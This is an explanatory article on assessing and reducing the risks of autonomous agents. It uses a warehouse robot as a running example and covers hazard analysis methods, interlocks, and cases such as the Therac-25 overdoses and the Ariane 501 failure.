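# Assessing the risks of autonomous agents before deployment, and avoiding harm when their planning fails

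## Basic terms: hazards, planners and protective functions

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its own actions to complete a task. Examples include warehouse robots, driverless cars, and programs that can change the records of a running business. Because an agent chooses its own actions, its designers cannot list in advance everything it will do, and some of its actions may hurt someone or break something. Before releasing an agent, engineers must therefore estimate what harm it could do and how often, and build something that prevents the harm when the agent chooses badly. Most of the vocabulary for this work comes from the safety engineering of machinery, and one imaginary machine is enough to explain it.

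### A robot among people

The machine is a warehouse robot with an arm on a wheeled base, which fetches boxes from shelves while people walk and work in the same aisles. *Robotics* (2025), a draft vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls such a machine a "mobile manipulator". The task planner is the part of an agent that decides what to do next to get the task done. When an order arrives, the robot's task planner breaks it into steps (drive to the aisle, raise the arm, grip the box, reverse out) and uses sensor data to pick each next step. The same terms apply whether the planner consists of a few hundred hand-written rules or a large learned model.

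Harm means injury to people, or damage to property, data or the environment. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, use nearly the same definition in *Safety aspects* (2014), their guide for people who write standards, but leave out data. The main machinery standard, ISO 12100, defines harm more narrowly. Its current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2010), includes only injury and damage to health, so a robot that crushes a pallet of glassware causes no harm under that definition.

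"Hazard" has two meanings in the literature, and the difference matters for agents. ISO defines a hazard as any potential source of harm, so a robot's moving arm is a hazard throughout the working day. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a manual for one method of hazard analysis, the systematic search, before use, for ways a system could cause harm. It defines a hazard as a state of the system that its designers never want and that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. By this definition, flying too close to another aircraft is a hazard, but flight itself is not, even though an aircraft in flight might crash, because aircraft are meant to fly.

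This second meaning suits agents better because it makes a hazard something the planner can cause and something else can prevent. The warehouse robot's main hazard is moving toward a person when it is already closer than its stopping distance. A worn brake is a possible cause of that state, not the hazard itself. Designers can control whether the robot enters that state, but whether anyone then gets hurt depends partly on luck, such as whether the person looks up.

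Risk combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is. According to ISO/IEC, the likelihood depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the warehouse, these are the number of people on foot, how often the planner steers the robot toward one of them, and whether that person has time and room to step aside. The planner determines only the second factor, so a manager who sends more staff into the aisles raises the risk even if the robot is unchanged.

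Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place. It is never zero, and ISO/IEC call it tolerable when society, by its current values, accepts it in the given context. Tolerability is a judgement and cannot be measured. Because some risk always remains, ISO/IEC also advise writers to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives, which readers take as a promise that nothing can go wrong. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", for example.

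### The protective function

A protective function exists only to prevent a particular harm, whatever the task planner commands. For example, a warehouse robot might have a laser scanner on its base, wired to a separate controller. When the scanner detects anything within two metres ahead, the controller cuts the drive and applies the brakes, and the planner cannot override it. ISO calls this a "safety function" and defines it as one whose failure can immediately increase risk. If the scanner fails, everyone in the aisle is immediately in more danger, whereas a failure in the robot's route optimiser only makes boxes arrive late.

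The protective function needs to take the robot toward a safe state, a condition that the system can reach and hold in which the risk of harm is acceptably low. A fallback is the manoeuvre or controller that takes it there. ISO's draft revision of its machinery standard, *Safety of machinery* (2025), uses the phrase "safe state" without defining it, perhaps because for most machines it obviously means stopping. But if the warehouse robot is holding a heavy box above head height, and its gripper opens whenever the power goes off, cutting the power drops the box on anyone underneath. The same draft requires that loads which could fall when the supply fails stay restrained or come down safely. So the robot's safe state is standing still with the brakes on and the gripper closed, and its fallback is a braking manoeuvre gentle enough not to tip it over.

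### How the assessment sets the requirement

The risk estimate made before release and the protective function both depend on the rate at which the planner creates the hazard. Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, a lecture slide on the international standard for electronic protective systems, gives the governing rule that engineers should assess the risk of the equipment independently of the countermeasures meant to reduce it.

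Suppose a test team runs the warehouse robot for a month with the scanner switched on and counts no collisions. This is encouraging for the robot as a whole, but it provides almost no evidence about the planner, which may have steered the robot at people forty times and been overridden by the scanner each time. If the team treats the absence of collisions as the planner's own record and then adds the scanner's reliability, it counts the scanner twice. The team should instead count the hazards the planner created, including those the scanner ended.

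Designers use that count to work out how reliable the scanner has to be. If a planner creates the hazard ten times as often, the protective function must fail a tenth as often to keep the residual risk the same. Engineers express this requirement as an integrity level, a graded limit on how often a protective function may fail.

If the planner's true rate is ten times the estimate, the residual risk is ten times what the designers accepted, even if the scanner meets its requirement exactly. Estimates can be wrong by much more than that. Leveson and Thomas describe a manufacturer of lithium-ion aircraft batteries that calculated a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours; in 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

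In its 2025 draft, ISO acknowledges that many applications allow only a qualitative estimate of risk and warns that a lack of past accidents does not prove that the risk is low. It advises designers to put their resources into reducing risk rather than making the estimate perfectly precise. This advice is sensible for a press that can be fenced off, but harder to follow for an agent among people, where the estimate determines how much the protective function must reduce the risk.

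### Design first, then guard, then warn

A protective function is not the first thing a machine designer should reach for. ISO 12100 sets an order:

1. Remove the hazard, or shrink the risk, through the design of the machine itself.
2. Guard against what is left, with barriers, protective devices and additions such as emergency stops.
3. Warn people about what still remains, through instructions, signs and training.

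ISO's draft puts design first because measures built into the machine are likely to keep working, whereas experience shows that even good safeguards fail or people defeat them, and that people may not follow instructions. Design is also the only step that can eliminate a hazard. The order looks settled, but the text is still under revision. *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, lists a further draft of July 2026, with public comment open until 14 September.

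In the warehouse, the first step might be a floor plan in which robots and people never share an aisle. This removes the collision hazard, but it also removes much of the reason for buying this particular robot. If robots and people do share aisles, designers can make the robot lighter and slower. Halving its speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. Designers can also size the gaps in the arm so that a hand either fits through without harm or cannot enter.

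If a robot's motor and gearing cannot drive it faster than walking pace, that speed limit holds under any planner, including later versions. But a limit written into the planner's own code holds only while the planner works, so it adds no protection when the planner fails.

The scanner belongs to the second step, and floor markings and staff training belong to the third. ISO does not let designers substitute warnings for the earlier steps. It also asks them to check after every step whether the new measure has created a new hazard. For instance, a fence around the robot's loading bay creates a place where the robot can trap someone.

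### Missed hazards and false alarms

A protective function can fail to act when it should, which is a missed hazard, or act when it should not, which is a false alarm. With a given sensor, designers can usually make one error less frequent only by making the other more frequent.

The scanner's two-metre range, for example, is a compromise between protecting people and stopping the robot too often. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second, the scanner and its controller take 0.2 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the robot by 1.5 metres a second every second. The stopping distance is the speed times the reaction time (0.3 metres) plus the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration (0.75 metres), or just over a metre in all. A range of 1.1 metres would barely protect someone standing still and would not protect someone stepping forward. A range of four metres would stop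 the robot whenever someone crossed the far end of the aisle. A slower robot would allow a better compromise. At half the speed it stops in about a third of a metre, so a shorter range could protect people without stopping the robot for most passers-by.

A protective device set to a wide range gives false alarms, which reduce output and lead people to tamper with the device. ISO tells designers to include the incentive to defeat a protective measure in the risk estimate. This incentive arises when the measure slows production, is awkward to use or blocks a task altogether.

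The best figures on how often this happens come from DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey that the German statutory accident insurers ran between 2020 and 2022. Its 839 respondents, most of them workplace safety professionals, estimated that 27.2% of machines on average had defeated safeguards, 17.2% for particular tasks and 10% permanently. They most often named finding and clearing faults as the task involved. Movable guards, which get in the way, had the highest figure, with 45.4% of respondents saying that people defeat them frequently or permanently. The figure was 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which workers find less of a hindrance. About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item on the same survey, gives an estimate of roughly 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from tampering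 with protective devices, some of them fatal.

These are questionnaire respondents' estimates, which varied widely, and the survey asked about hindrance in general rather than false alarms. Still, a false alarm hinders workers without protecting anyone, so they would probably tolerate it no better than a guard that does some good. If they tape over a scanner to stop the false alarms, it will miss every hazard.

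An unneeded intervention can also do harm directly. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous to deploy in the air, so the aircraft's software locks them until sensors indicate that the wheels are on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that sense weight on the wheels did not close, so the reversers stayed locked. The pilots expected reverse thrust and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. A milder example is a warehouse robot that halts without cause in a fire exit or right in front of a forklift.

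### Three ways a planner fails

The simplest failure is a broken component. For example, a camera cable works loose, the planner stops receiving images of half the aisle, and the robot turns and hits someone. Parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure on a test bench.

In other cases nothing breaks and the program follows its specification, but the specification is wrong. Suppose the designers required the planner to keep the robot a metre away from anyone standing on the floor, but forgot about people on ladders. The planner could then send the robot close past a ladder without violating its specification. Leveson and Thomas describe a more serious case, the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but nobody had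 included it in the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

The world can also differ from what the designers assumed. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Such movement is a reasonable sign of theft, but it also happens when a car is on a ferry. Leveson and Thomas report that the ferry system came to a standstill while staff looked for tow trucks. To limit such surprises, designers state an operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as places, speeds and weather. ISO starts a risk assessment with a similar step, setting the limits of the machine. The 2025 draft also adds a new cause of malfunction, the unintended "self-evolving" behaviour of artificial intelligence. In that case the designers' assumptions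 about the agent itself fail, because its planner has changed since the engineers tested it.

There is no sharp distinction between a wrong specification and a wrong assumption, and the ladder could count as either. Both are much more clearly distinct from a broken part. A spare camera helps when a camera breaks, but a second copy of a wrong specification has the same error.

A protective function must be independent of the task planner, so that whatever makes the planner fail does not also make the protective function fail. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one cause disables two parts that were meant to back each other up. In the 2013 aircraft battery case, for example, fans and valves were supposed to carry smoke away from the cabin if a battery malfunctioned, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them, and the valves could not move.

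A shared sensor causes the same problem in the warehouse robot. If the planner and the emergency braking both rely on one camera, low sun through the loading door blinds both at once. Giving the braking a separate laser scanner fixes this, but the two systems may still share an assumption. For example, the planner's routes and the scanner's two-metre range may both be based on a dry floor. If a film of oil cuts the braking force to a third, the stopping distance grows from about one metre to more than two and a half. The planner then routes the robot too close to a person, and although the scanner detects them as designed, the robot can't stop in time and hits them.

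ISO recommends using different designs or technologies to guard against failures with a common cause, because duplication helps only when one copy fails and the other keeps working. The designs must differ in their assumptions as well as their hardware, and differences in assumptions are difficult to verify from a wiring diagram. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that even different authors make some of the same mistakes.

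## 1949 to 1987: hazard lists, fault trees and hardware interlocks

Engineers have to know how a robot's planner and scanner can each fail before they can check whether the two could fail together. The oldest systematic way to find out starts from the parts list.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a machine could fail and trace the effects of each failure. The US military introduced the method in 1949. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) gives the same year but notes that the literature disagrees about the method's origin. *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (Reliability Analysis Center, 1993), a US defence guide, credits NASA, which was founded in 1958.

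By the 1990s, according to the same guide, the most widely accepted procedure was the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). Engineers following it define what counts as a failure, draw a block diagram of the system, and then ask whether each part could operate too early, fail to operate on time, work only intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output, or deliver less than it should.

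For the warehouse robot's gripper, "lose its output" means that the jaws open while the robot is carrying a box. The engineers trace the failure upward through the machine, from the immediate effect (the gripper opens) to the effect one level up (the arm drops its load) and the end effect (a heavy box lands on someone). They then grade the failure by its worst plausible result, from Category I (possible death) to Category IV (an unplanned repair). A falling box is Category I, so they look for a design change, such as a spring that keeps the jaws shut when the power fails.

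Engineers normally analyze each failure as if it were the only one in the system, but a backup needs a different analysis. If the robot's scanner stops detecting anything and gives no sign of it, usually nothing happens, because the planner stops the robot anyway. The Department of Defense therefore tells engineers to assume that a second failure follows an undetectable one, and to examine a backup under the conditions that make it necessary. For the scanner, this means assuming that the planner is already steering the robot toward someone.

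The method has a large gap for agents because the 1980 standard "does not apply to software". It also starts from parts that fail, so it would probably miss a planner that passes too close to a ladder because its designers did not consider ladders. The Department of Defense complained that engineers often did the analysis too late, or in too much isolation from the designers, to improve the design.

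### Fault tree analysis

Engineers build a fault tree in the opposite direction, starting with the accident they want to prevent. They write down its immediate causes, then the causes of those, and stop at events whose frequency they can estimate. In a manual on the method, Boeing traces it to Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1962. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns with developing it to help the US Air Force evaluate the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. There was no record of accidental launches, so engineers could estimate their probability only by combining smaller failures that they could count.

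Two kinds of junction, or gate, connect the events. As IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains, the event above an OR gate happens if any one of the events below it happens. An AND gate needs all of them. For the warehouse robot, the event at the top is "robot hits a person", and an AND gate joins three events beneath it:

- A person steps into the robot's path, 10 times a day.
- The planner fails to stop the robot, in 1 case in 100.
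- The scanner fails to stop it, in 1 case in 1,000.

An AND gate multiplies the numbers below it, which gives 10 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0001 collisions a day, or one every 10,000 days (about 27 years). A warehouse with 50 of these robots, each meeting people equally often, would have a collision about every 200 days, even though the rate for one robot may sound acceptable.

The planner's 1 in 100 probability has its own branch, where an OR gate might join a loose camera cable (2 cases in 1,000), a misjudged distance (3 in 1,000) and a failure to recognise a person (5 in 1,000). When probabilities are this small, adding them gives a good approximation of the combined probability, here 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100.

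Designers can also start from an acceptable collision rate and work back to the integrity level the scanner needs. Suppose the warehouse will accept one collision per robot in 1,000 years, or 365,000 days. The planner fails in front of a person 0.1 times a day, so the scanner will have to act about 36,500 times in that period and may fail only once. That is about 3 failures per 100,000 demands, a requirement more than 30 times as strict as before.

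The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that oil on the floor causes 1 in 100 of the planner's failures to stop the robot, and that the scanner cannot stop the robot on oil either. The scanner then fails in slightly more than 1 in 100 of the cases where the planner has failed, and the expected gap between collisions drops from 27 years to about two and a half. A better scanner hardly helps, because even one that never failed on a dry floor would leave a collision every 2.7 years on average.

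A careful analyst draws the oil as a separate event that feeds both branches. But if the analyst doesn't think of the oil, the arithmetic won't show that it is missing.

### The hazard and operability study

The British chemical company ICI developed a method for finding causes that nobody has thought of yet. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a UK defence ministry guide, ICI had reviewed the techniques in use around the company and concluded that their quality depended too much on who took part. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) describes an early study in which three people spent three days a week for four months examining the design of a phenol plant. The approach became the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. ICI kept its courses in-house until 1974, when the first one open to outsiders sold out shortly after the disaster at the Flixborough chemical works.

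The team starts from what the designers intend to happen and applies a fixed list of guide words to it. Each word suggests a deviation, and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and what safeguards already exist. The method works for actions as well as pipes and valves, and Rausand (2005) notes that engineers have extended it to complex operations and software. For the warehouse robot, one intended action might be "drive down the aisle at 1.5 metres a second and stop beside the shelf".

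| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The robot does not move | Flat battery | It blocks the aisle, perhaps in an emergency |
| More | It drives too fast | A new planner version with a higher speed setting | Above about 2.2 metres a second, it needs more than the scanner's two metres to stop |
| Late | It brakes too late | An overloaded computer | It overshoots into a crossing aisle |
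| Reverse | It drives backwards | A wrong sign in a wheel command | The scanner looks only ahead, so nothing protects a person behind |

The last row is serious because this robot backs out of aisles as part of its normal work, leaving anyone behind it unprotected several times an hour. A parts list might not reveal this, since no part has failed, and the fault tree above assumes the scanner is pointing at the person.

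A HAZOP gives no probabilities, and the guide words did not entirely solve ICI's original problem. SCI still describes the technique as needing intuition and good judgement from the team. A HAZOP also depends on a statement of what the machine is supposed to do. The team can write this down completely for a press or a pump, but for an agent that chooses its own actions, they can only work through the kinds of action available to it, and they need to return to the list whenever a new planner adds more.

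### Interlocks and the fail-safe principle

Once engineers have found a hazard, they need a protective function that still works when parts of the system fail. Railways had been building such functions since the nineteenth century.

An interlock is a device that makes an action impossible unless some condition holds. In a traditional signal box, metal bars between the levers lock a signal's lever until the points ahead are in the right position, so even a tired or mistaken signaller cannot clear the signal too early.

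The fail-safe principle is that a loss of power or signal should lead to the safe state. In a railway track circuit, a small current flows along the rails of an empty section and holds a relay closed, which allows the signal to show green. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and the current bypasses the relay, which drops open under its own weight and turns the signal red. A flat battery, a cut wire or a broken rail can also open the relay.

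In effect, the designers have turned missed hazards into false alarms. Trains sometimes wait at a red signal with nothing ahead of them, which railways accept because a stationary train is usually safe. But the principle covers only the failures that designers can arrange to produce a red signal. Heavy rust on the rails, for example, can insulate the wheels, so that the relay stays closed with a train in the section.

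Railways also separate train protection from train driving. On an automated line, the driving system controls acceleration, coasting and braking to keep the train on schedule. The protection system only enforces a speed limit and a stopping point, applying the emergency brake if the train exceeds either limit. Engineers can therefore replace the driving system without proving again that the protection system is safe, as long as the new driving system cannot interfere with it.

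The warehouse robot can use the same arrangement. Its scanner sends a steady current while the path is clear, and the drive works only while that current flows. Springs apply the brakes unless power holds them off. If someone cuts the scanner's cable, the robot stops.

### The first robot deaths

Early factory robots often had less protection than this. Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant, was reportedly the first person to die in a robot accident, in 1979. The robot fetched parts from storage, much like the warehouse robot. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, write that workers thought the robot was too slow, so Williams had to climb into the rack to help. The one-ton machine kept working in silence and struck his head. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family argued in court that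 the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. The jury ordered the robot's manufacturer to pay them $10 million.

In 1981 a robot at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in Japan killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker who had gone to deal with a malfunction. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written in Blood* reports that the plant had a safety fence that would cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it.

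Fences with interlocked gates still became the standard safeguard. Opening the gate cuts the robot's power, so it cannot move when someone enters that way, and people outside the fence are beyond its reach whatever its program does. Governments also began to regulate robots. Japan had more than 90,000 of them in 1982, when Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues studied robot accidents in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA*. In 1983 the country amended its safety ordinance to classify some work with robots as dangerous, according to *Labor Law*, a review of Japanese legislation.

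An interlocked gate protects workers only if there is no easier way in. On 21 July 1984, a robot in an American die-casting shop pinned and killed an operator inside a safety rail with an interlocked gate. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from the CDC, the US public health agency, describes gaps of 32 inches at one end of the rail and 19 inches at the other. The man had either walked through a gap or climbed the rail. He had been trained and warned not to do this, and his colleagues had seen him inside before. He may have been clearing scrap metal from the floor. The employer later replaced the rail with a chain-link fence.

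Williams and Urada both approached a robot because it was not working properly, and this seems to be how such accidents usually happen. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analysed Japanese accidents and found that the most common cause was people entering the robot's working area for maintenance and inspection. The German insurers' survey suggests the same.

This is a problem for the fault tree above, which treats the 10 daily encounters and the planner's failure rate of 1 in 100 as independent. If the planner gets stuck more often, people also walk up to the robot more often to free it, so both numbers rise.

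A fence also cannot protect people from a robot that works among them. Standards for such robots came only decades later. Meanwhile, designers of other equipment were replacing physical interlocks with software.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the machine's history from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They had little information from inside the company, but their account is still the most detailed available.

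The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment used an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment. The beam hit a metal target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The main hazard was that the strong beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong position, leaving nothing between the beam and the patient.

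Independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this on the earlier Therac-20. Its computer was added for convenience, and the machine could work without it. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied on software for much of its function. One programmer had written that software over several years, partly by reusing code from the older machines.

AECL drew a fault tree in March 1983 but left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. The tree did include "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 1 in 100 billion (10⁻¹¹), and "Computer selects wrong mode", with a probability of 4 in a billion (4 × 10⁻⁹). Leveson and Turner found no justification for either figure, and AECL's assumptions suggest that both covered only computer hardware faults.

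AECL installed eleven machines. If the larger figure was the chance per treatment, and each machine gave 100 treatments a day, the wrong mode would be selected about once in 600 years across all eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. A typical single dose is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
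|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts and minor disability |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of complications after five months |
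| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications |

The doses are rough, since clinics that recreated the faults measured very different amounts.

At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. One part of the program had already set up the beam from her first entry and missed the correction. Another part read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. Leveson and Turner explain that the software apparently had no check for a mismatch between the beam setting and the turntable position. The error appeared only when someone edited quickly, so AECL's engineers could not reproduce it after the first Tyler accident and said that an overdose was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked it out with the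 operator after the second accident.

The overdose was so intense that it saturated the chambers measuring the dose, and the display showed only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Therac-25 machines often paused. A therapist at another clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator testified that she had become insensitive to them.

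The best evidence about the missing interlocks comes from the older machine, the Therac-20. One at the University of Chicago blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started to use it. Frank Borger, the physicist there, found that the students' unusual editing was triggering the same software error as at Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error had been a nuisance for years but had never hurt anyone.

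A different software error caused the sixth overdose, at Yakima in 1987. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a certain variable was zero. It added one to this variable on every pass through a setup routine, but the variable could not exceed 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. At Yakima, the operator pressed a button when the variable was zero. After Tyler, AECL had planned software and hardware changes, including a circuit to cut the beam after a single excessive pulse of radiation, regardless of which software error caused the pulse. According to AECL's quality assurance manager, the planned changes would have prevented the Yakima accident too, but nobody had installed them yet.

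Earlier, after the Hamilton accident, a consultant to the clinic had also recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position, and Canadian regulators had asked AECL for one in November 1985. AECL instead blamed a faulty switch, modified it, and told hospitals that the analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns that December, the hospital's physicist discounted an overdose partly because of that figure.

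The final correction plan of July 1987 included the sensor, the hardware shutdown circuit and further interlocks on the beam. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not of software alone, so code that was harmless in one machine can kill in another. They advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control, and to design systems so that no single software error can cause a catastrophe. They argue that fixing individual bugs is not enough because "there is always another software bug". In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, which can take away their independence.

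AECL's later risk estimates were less extreme but no better founded. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the 1993 article, describes new fault trees in which the company gave every kind of software event the same rate, 1 in 10,000 per hour, based on the machine's past performance. Leveson and Turner compare this to using one failure rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code, who found no errors in the functions that spread the beam and selected its energy, but the code was too complex to give much confidence in them. AECL fitted interlocks for those two functions that did not depend on the computer.

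## 1986 to 2011: why software failures resist counting

The Therac-25 needed hardware interlocks because a single software error could kill. Some engineers hoped to solve the same problem within the software through N-version programming, in which several people write the program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If each of three versions is wrong on 1 input in 1,000, and they fail independently, at least two will be wrong together on only about 3 inputs in a million.

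### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked alone and debugged their programs with their own tests and 15 worked examples. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same errors from all of them.

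Knight and Leveson ran each of the students' programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight did.

Even independent programs will sometimes fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson used the programs' individual failure rates to calculate how often to expect this, which works out at about 126 times in a million inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was 100 standard deviations higher, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

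About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one student forgot to check for both zero and 180 degrees when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the shared faults. The student with the most experience of real-time programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other students.

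Programs developed separately can also fail together without containing the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and no chance of failing on an easy one. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If these failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 1 input in a million. But if the first version fails, the input must be hard, so the second has a 10% chance of failing too. Both therefore fail on 1 input in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

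### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in a 1990 paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said that the students had programmed casually and that 200 tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before those 200 tests, and that the programs failed less often than those in UCLA's own earlier experiment. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, against 27% at UCLA, although the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

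The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment in which programmers removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, only one pair of which was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, since different faults can cause failures on the same input, and that UCLA had published no failure rates. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

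Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised a third, stronger objection: a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failed versions agree on it. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Their reply holds for an aircraft's flight controls, but less so for a machine with a safe state. They had themselves described railway signalling around Gothenburg that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. A warehouse robot could likewise stop when its programs disagree.

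The strongest reply to the critics was a repeat of the experiment by a NASA-led group that included one of them, John Kelly. The group had 20 programs written at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the results, published in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), also showed that the programs did not fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the original faults in detail and concluded that minor changes to the way the programmers worked would do little to reduce shared failures.

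Extra versions still helped. Groups of three programs from the original experiment, with a majority vote, failed on about 1 input in 25,000, compared with 1 in 1,400 for a single program. That is an improvement of about 18 times, but it would have been about 600 times if the programs had failed independently. Les Hatton, in a 1997 analysis of the same data cited in Daniels and Tudor's *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), put the average gain lower, at 5 to 9 times, but still judged it worthwhile where failure is expensive. Cost used to be the main obstacle, and language models have nearly removed it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are now using them to produce many versions of a program. Versions from one model might well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

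### Ariane 501

A second copy of the same program does not protect against its errors. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996).

The rocket had two inertial reference units, which track its position and orientation. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) describes them as identical in hardware and software. One was active and the other was on standby to take over immediately. Their software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

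During the flight this software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, but the number was larger than 32,767, the most that format can hold. The programmers had protected some other conversions against this error but not this one, so the unit's computer halted, as its requirements specified. Kristiansen (1996), quoting the official summary, puts the backup's failure at 36.7 seconds. RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure* explains that the active unit halted just after the backup, which left the rocket with no working unit to switch to.

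Halting a unit makes sense when a circuit breaks, because the other unit probably still works, but it is a bad response to an error that both units contain. The faulty conversion belonged to a function for aligning the units that had no use after lift-off. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* first recommends switching that function off at lift-off and running only the software needed in flight. The board also wanted sensors to keep sending their best available data instead of shutting down.

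### Testing without a failure

If designers cannot multiply failure rates together, they might try to measure the failure rate of the whole system. The best possible test result is no failures, and a short formula gives how long the test would need to run.

Assume that failures occur at a constant average rate r per hour. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(−rt). The testers want to run for long enough that a system with rate r, or a worse one, would have had no more than a 5% chance of passing. They therefore set e^(−rt) = 0.05 and solve for t:

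t = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

To show with 95% confidence that software meets a failure-rate requirement, testers must run it without failure for about three times the required average time between failures. A requirement of one failure in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing, or four months. For civil airliners, regulators require fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, which takes about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this requirement leaves roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

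The same formula works for demands instead of hours and, in later work on driverless cars, for miles. The warehouse robot's scanner is allowed to fail only once in 36,500 demands, so it needs to pass about 109,500 in a row. The planner creates a demand only once every ten days, so a single robot in normal use would take 3,000 years to face that many. Testers who roll a dummy into its path once a minute, day and night, could finish in 76 days.

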